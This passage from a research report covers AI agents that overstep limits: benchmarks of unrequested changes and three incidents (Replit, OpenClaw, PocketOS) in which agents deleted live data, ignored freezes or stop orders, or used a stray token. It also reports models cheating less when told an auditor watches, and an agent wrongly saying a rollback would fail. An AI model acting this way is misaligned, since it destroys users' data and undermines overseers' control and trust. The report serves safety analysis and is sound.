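Ozer and Nti found a similar pattern in some released models. In half of their original runs, they told the model in the prompt that a human auditor would review every file change. Kimi K3 cheated in 57 of 60 runs without this notice and 26 of 60 with it, and GPT-5.6's rate fell from 97% to 75%. DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemini cheated about as often either way.

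### Limits that nobody stated

Users leave most limits unstated. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often coding agents do more than a harmless request requires, such as deleting unrelated files or wiping an old backup of login details. It compared the same scenarios with and without a statement of what the agent was authorised to do. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, overstepped in 0.0% of scenarios with the statement and 17.1% without it. These figures and the reported significance test imply 0 and 13 of 76 scenarios, so the true rate with the statement could still be as high as about 4%. Removing the statement raised the rate by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points on every underlying model the paper compared.

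Qu and colleagues treat this as a problem for benchmarks, because an agent can match its actions to the statement without working out sensible limits for itself. The same result is encouraging for users, because a statement of what the agent may do protects everything else without listing it, like the freezing default described earlier. But the statement was only an instruction, and the scenarios did not pressure the agent to ignore it.

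*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that the full benchmark has 500 scenarios and tested four agent products in about 7,500 runs. Products that act without asking overstepped substantially more often than OpenHands, which asks before it continues. This is consistent with the argument that agents should ask the user, although the products also differ in other ways.

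A fixed set of scenarios may miss an agent's particular weaknesses, so *SNARE* (2026) adapts its scenarios to each agent. It covers 24 types of overreach. In one example, an agent preparing a database migration copies the live database's login details into a file instead of referring to where they are stored. The migration works either way, so checking only that it worked would not reveal the leak.

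Other benchmarks count changes to the state of the computer. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) defines unintended behaviour as a change to the system or an application beyond what the user intended, such as a deleted file, a new network setting or a message to the wrong person. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports these rates for the worst agent in each category:

| Unrequested change | Highest rate |
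|---|---|
| Changed parts of the code that the task did not require | 59.3% |
| Modified unrelated files during file-management tasks | 21.5% |
| Altered the system's environment, for example by installing software | 53.0% |
| Left extra test or draft scripts behind during system tasks | 79% |

Some of these matter less than others, since a leftover script is easy to delete. But the agents often appeared to have completed their tasks, so someone who checked only the requested result would not have noticed.

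Some harms become visible only when an agent combines information from different places. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer through its screen, in scenarios involving allergies, medicines, pregnancy and child safety. Suppose one screen mentions a guest's nut allergy and another shows the cake that the user wants to order. Neither fact is alarming alone, and no instruction tells the agent to avoid nuts. The benchmark's full title describes agents that "Know the Harm Between Screens, and Commit It Anyway". A second version of each task changes one sentence to make the condition explicit and keeps everything on the computer the same, so any difference in behaviour comes from that sentence. The benchmark scores agents using logs of what happened, without a language model as judge.

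A state goal could prevent the nut order if someone thought to write it. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) explains that nobody can write all such goals in advance, because a scoring guide for a shopping task lists what the agent should do, not every unrequested item it might add to the cart. It recommends a separate review of the whole run to look for side effects. Such a review could detect changes that no goal mentions, but only after the agent has made them.

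*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions. Failure to follow users' explicit instructions was the largest single cause of problems, at 36.5%. In 10.2% of the failures, the agent went beyond the request, sometimes by treating a question about the code as permission to change it.

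## Incidents in which agents did damage while pursuing a task

Benchmark researchers decide in advance what damage to check for, but in ordinary use, people often learn that something needed protection only when it disappears. Three incidents from 2025 and 2026 are documented well enough to reconstruct. In each, the agent exceeded a limit that someone had given it in words but that no software enforced.

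### The code freeze at Replit

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, an online community for founders of software companies. In July 2025 he spent over 100 hours building an app for it on Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs programs from requests in plain English. On the ninth day, according to SaaStr, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

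Lemkin had declared what Fortune (2025) calls a "code and action freeze", a period in which nothing in the live system may change. The freeze consisted of messages to the agent. It is unclear how often he repeated the instruction. SaaStr mentions eleven warnings in capital letters against changing code, but The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) reports his remark about eleven warnings alongside a different complaint, that the agent had filled a database with 4,000 invented people. According to The Stack, Lemkin never published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events.

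The agent was able to delete live data because the development version of the app, where it worked, shared a database with the live version. SaaStr had not realised this. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted live data. The agent's explanation was that it "panicked" when database queries returned nothing, but this explanation was generated after the event, so it is weak evidence of what led to the deletion.

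Lemkin suspected the loss when he returned to the project after a break. The agent then told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, could not recover the database. He tried one anyway and it worked. The Stack notes that Replit's quick-start guide already described rollbacks as covering database changes.

Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, improving its restore function and adding a mode for planning without changing code. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify a live database and reads from a read-only copy. The agent's changes to the structure of the development database still reach the live one when the user publishes the app, but Replit flags any that could remove data and waits for the user's approval.

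The freeze was harder to fix. On 20 July, Lemkin wrote that the agent had broken another freeze within seconds. SaaStr doubts that a planning mode is a true freeze.

### An assistant that lost the instruction to wait

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an open-source agent called OpenClaw to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to". Willison (2026) reproduces her posts about what followed and describes her screenshot of the conversation.

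A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so agent software shortens long conversations, a step called *compaction*. According to Yue, her inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and the shortened conversation no longer contained her instruction. The same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. She was not sure compaction was the whole cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed something.

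The agent deleted hundreds of emails. One of its commands was meant to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. Yue saw this happening and sent four messages from her phone between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, three of them orders to stop, but the agent carried on. She ran to the computer hosting it and shut down the agent's processes.

The agent later told Yue that it had saved her rule to its memory. That might protect the rule from the next compaction, but the model can still fail to follow it. The developers made a firmer change to the software, which now aborts when it receives certain phrases, including "stop openclaw" and the exact words "do not do that", both of which Yue had sent (OpenClaw, 2026). This lets a user stop the agent sooner once damage has begun, but it doesn't help the agent retain an instruction to wait.

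### A test task that reached live bookings

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. Its founder, Crane, describes an incident on 24 April 2026 in the post *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Crane had given the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes.

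The agent tried to fix a mismatch in login details by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It searched for an access token, which works like a password, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web addresses. The volume held live data and backups, and a single request deleted both in nine seconds.

This agent also had written rules. When asked to explain itself, it quoted one that forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands" (git is a tool that tracks versions of code) unless the user asked for them. The agent sent its request to Railway without using git, so it arguably followed that rule as worded, although its "confession" lists the rule among those it broke. It did break another rule, which told it never to guess. An action constraint covers the actions its author thought of, and whoever wrote the git rule had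 not thought of Railway.

Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from companies that had no record of their bookings, and the newest backup Crane could use was three months old. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, after Crane published his post. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), a Railway employee gives the company's side and explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable when they were not.

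Deletions through Railway's website already became permanent only after 48 hours, but the agent had used a programming interface with no such delay. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same 48-hour delay for that interface, and Abdelwahab adds that the company now also delays the deletion of backups.

Crane writes that every Railway token is effectively unrestricted. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including ones tied to a single project or environment, but concedes that the website did not make the choice obvious. The two are partly talking about different limits, because Crane wanted a token that could only manage web addresses, while the narrower tokens restrict where a token works. A token for the live environment could presumably still delete that environment's data.

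Other cases look similar, though less is known about them. Ferreira describes how Claude Code deleted a developer's live setup, including the database and its snapshots. He blames broad permissions and the assumption that the agent would understand what a second website was for. A Russian security news site reported in July that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data (Antipov, 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*).

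### The limits rewritten as maintenance goals

| Case | The limit in words | A maintenance goal | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Change nothing without permission | Every record stays in the live database, and the program's files match a saved copy | From the start of the freeze until Lemkin lifts it |
| OpenClaw | Don't act until told to | Every message in the inbox at the start stays where it is | From the request until Yue approves a list |
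| PocketOS | No destructive git commands, and no guessing | The live volume exists, and a backup less than a day old exists somewhere else | From the start of the staging task until a day after it ends |

In Yue's case, the agent must leave the inbox alone until she approves a list, even if she never does. This is the weak form of "until". A code freeze in the usual sense covers the program but may not cover the data, so writing out the Replit goal requires deciding whether to include the data.

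Nobody ran a checker for goals like these in any of the three cases. The answers below are therefore inferences from the published accounts.

| Case | Could a checker have observed the variable? | Was a conflict visible before the agent started? | Would permissions alone have been enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Yes | Only if the checker knew that the two versions shared a database | Yes for the data; the code needed a permission that changed with time |
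| OpenClaw | Yes | No | Yes until approval, but not after it |
| PocketOS | Yes, from Railway's records | No | Yes |

*Observation.* Software can easily count records, list the messages in a folder or check with a hosting company whether a volume exists. Deciding whether a change breaches the goal is harder. As with the goal about the cat, this goal would also stop Yue from moving her own mail. The checker would need a log of who made each change, or the goal would need exceptions.

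A monitor that checked Yue's inbox every few seconds could have stopped the agent after the first few messages and saved most of the mail. At PocketOS, a single request did all the damage, so a monitor would only have reported the loss. Preventing it would have required a check on the request before it ran, like the check on the write tools in the simulated bank.

A feasibility check at the start would probably have found no conflict in the OpenClaw and PocketOS requests, because the conflicts arose only from the agents' later choices. An agent can suggest deletions without deleting anything, and a staging task doesn't require touching live data.

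The Replit case is different because Lemkin later found that the service could not guarantee that testing the program wouldn't delete a database. If development and live data share a database, "run the tests" and "keep every record" may be impossible to satisfy together, and a planner with those facts could have reported the conflict before the agent acted. But SaaStr believed there were two databases, so a model it wrote would have had a separate state variable for each, and deleting the development data would have passed the check. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had similarly guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging. Checking its actions against a declared goal would have repeated this mistake unless the checker took its model from the hosting company's records instead of the user's or the agent's beliefs.

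Denying the agent a particular permission would have prevented the main loss in each of the three cases, and it is much simpler than building a goal network. Replit later did this for live databases. Yue's agent needed only read access to make suggestions. At PocketOS, a token limited to web addresses could not have deleted a volume.

Permissions work less well when the agent needs the same access to do its job that it could use to do damage. A coding agent must be able to change code on most days, so to enforce a freeze, Replit would have to withdraw that access when the freeze starts and restore it when the freeze ends. Once Yue approves a list of messages to delete, her agent needs permission to delete, but ordinary permission would also let it delete messages that aren't on the list. The declared goal is useful here because it specifies which messages or files must survive and until when,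 so software can check each deletion against it.

Railway's 48-hour delay protects a weaker goal than the one in the table. It lets the company get the data back, which satisfies "the volume exists at the end", but the rental companies needed their bookings continuously. They would still have been without them until somebody noticed and pressed undo, which might take minutes, compared with more than a day in April.

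### What case reports cannot show

Some reports blame an agent that was not involved. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted a season of a reality show from a production company's server. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that the broadcaster, TV4, had investigated and found that human error was responsible and no AI was involved. The season had in fact been lost, because a backup had also failed, and TV4 had to postpone the premiere to 2027.

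Other accounts get the outcome wrong. The AI-generated text in OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records permanent data loss, although Lemkin had restored the data. Anyone who read only Crane's post would also wrongly think that three months of bookings were permanently lost. Some stories cannot be checked, such as TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, which relies on a Reddit post that has since disappeared.

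Even accurate reports do not show how often agents do this kind of damage. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, published by Cyera, a company that sells security software for AI agents, counts 188 cases in which an agent caused damage without any attacker. The rate would be about one in 5,300 if those cases came from a million agent tasks, but about one in 5.3 million if they came from a billion. Neither figure would be the true rate, because the count leaves out unpublished cases. Companies have reasons to keep such losses quiet, while a founder who has lost a database may want publicity.

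Case reports are especially poor evidence about breaches that go unnoticed. Lemkin, Yue and Crane all lost something large and obvious. If Yue's agent had deleted three old messages and then presented its suggestions, she might never have known that it had ignored her instruction. Her weeks of success with the test inbox also show that an instruction can seem more reliable than it is when the agent has followed it so far. These incidents do not show how often declared state goals fail, because none of the three people had declared any in a form that software could check.

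A company could estimate the rate of hidden breaches by picking finished tasks at random and comparing the state of its systems before and after each one to check whether the agent stayed within the user's limits. If one task in 10,000 breaks a limit, a sample of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of containing no breach. The company would need to examine about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance of finding at least one, and it would still miss breaches involving any variables it didn't compare.
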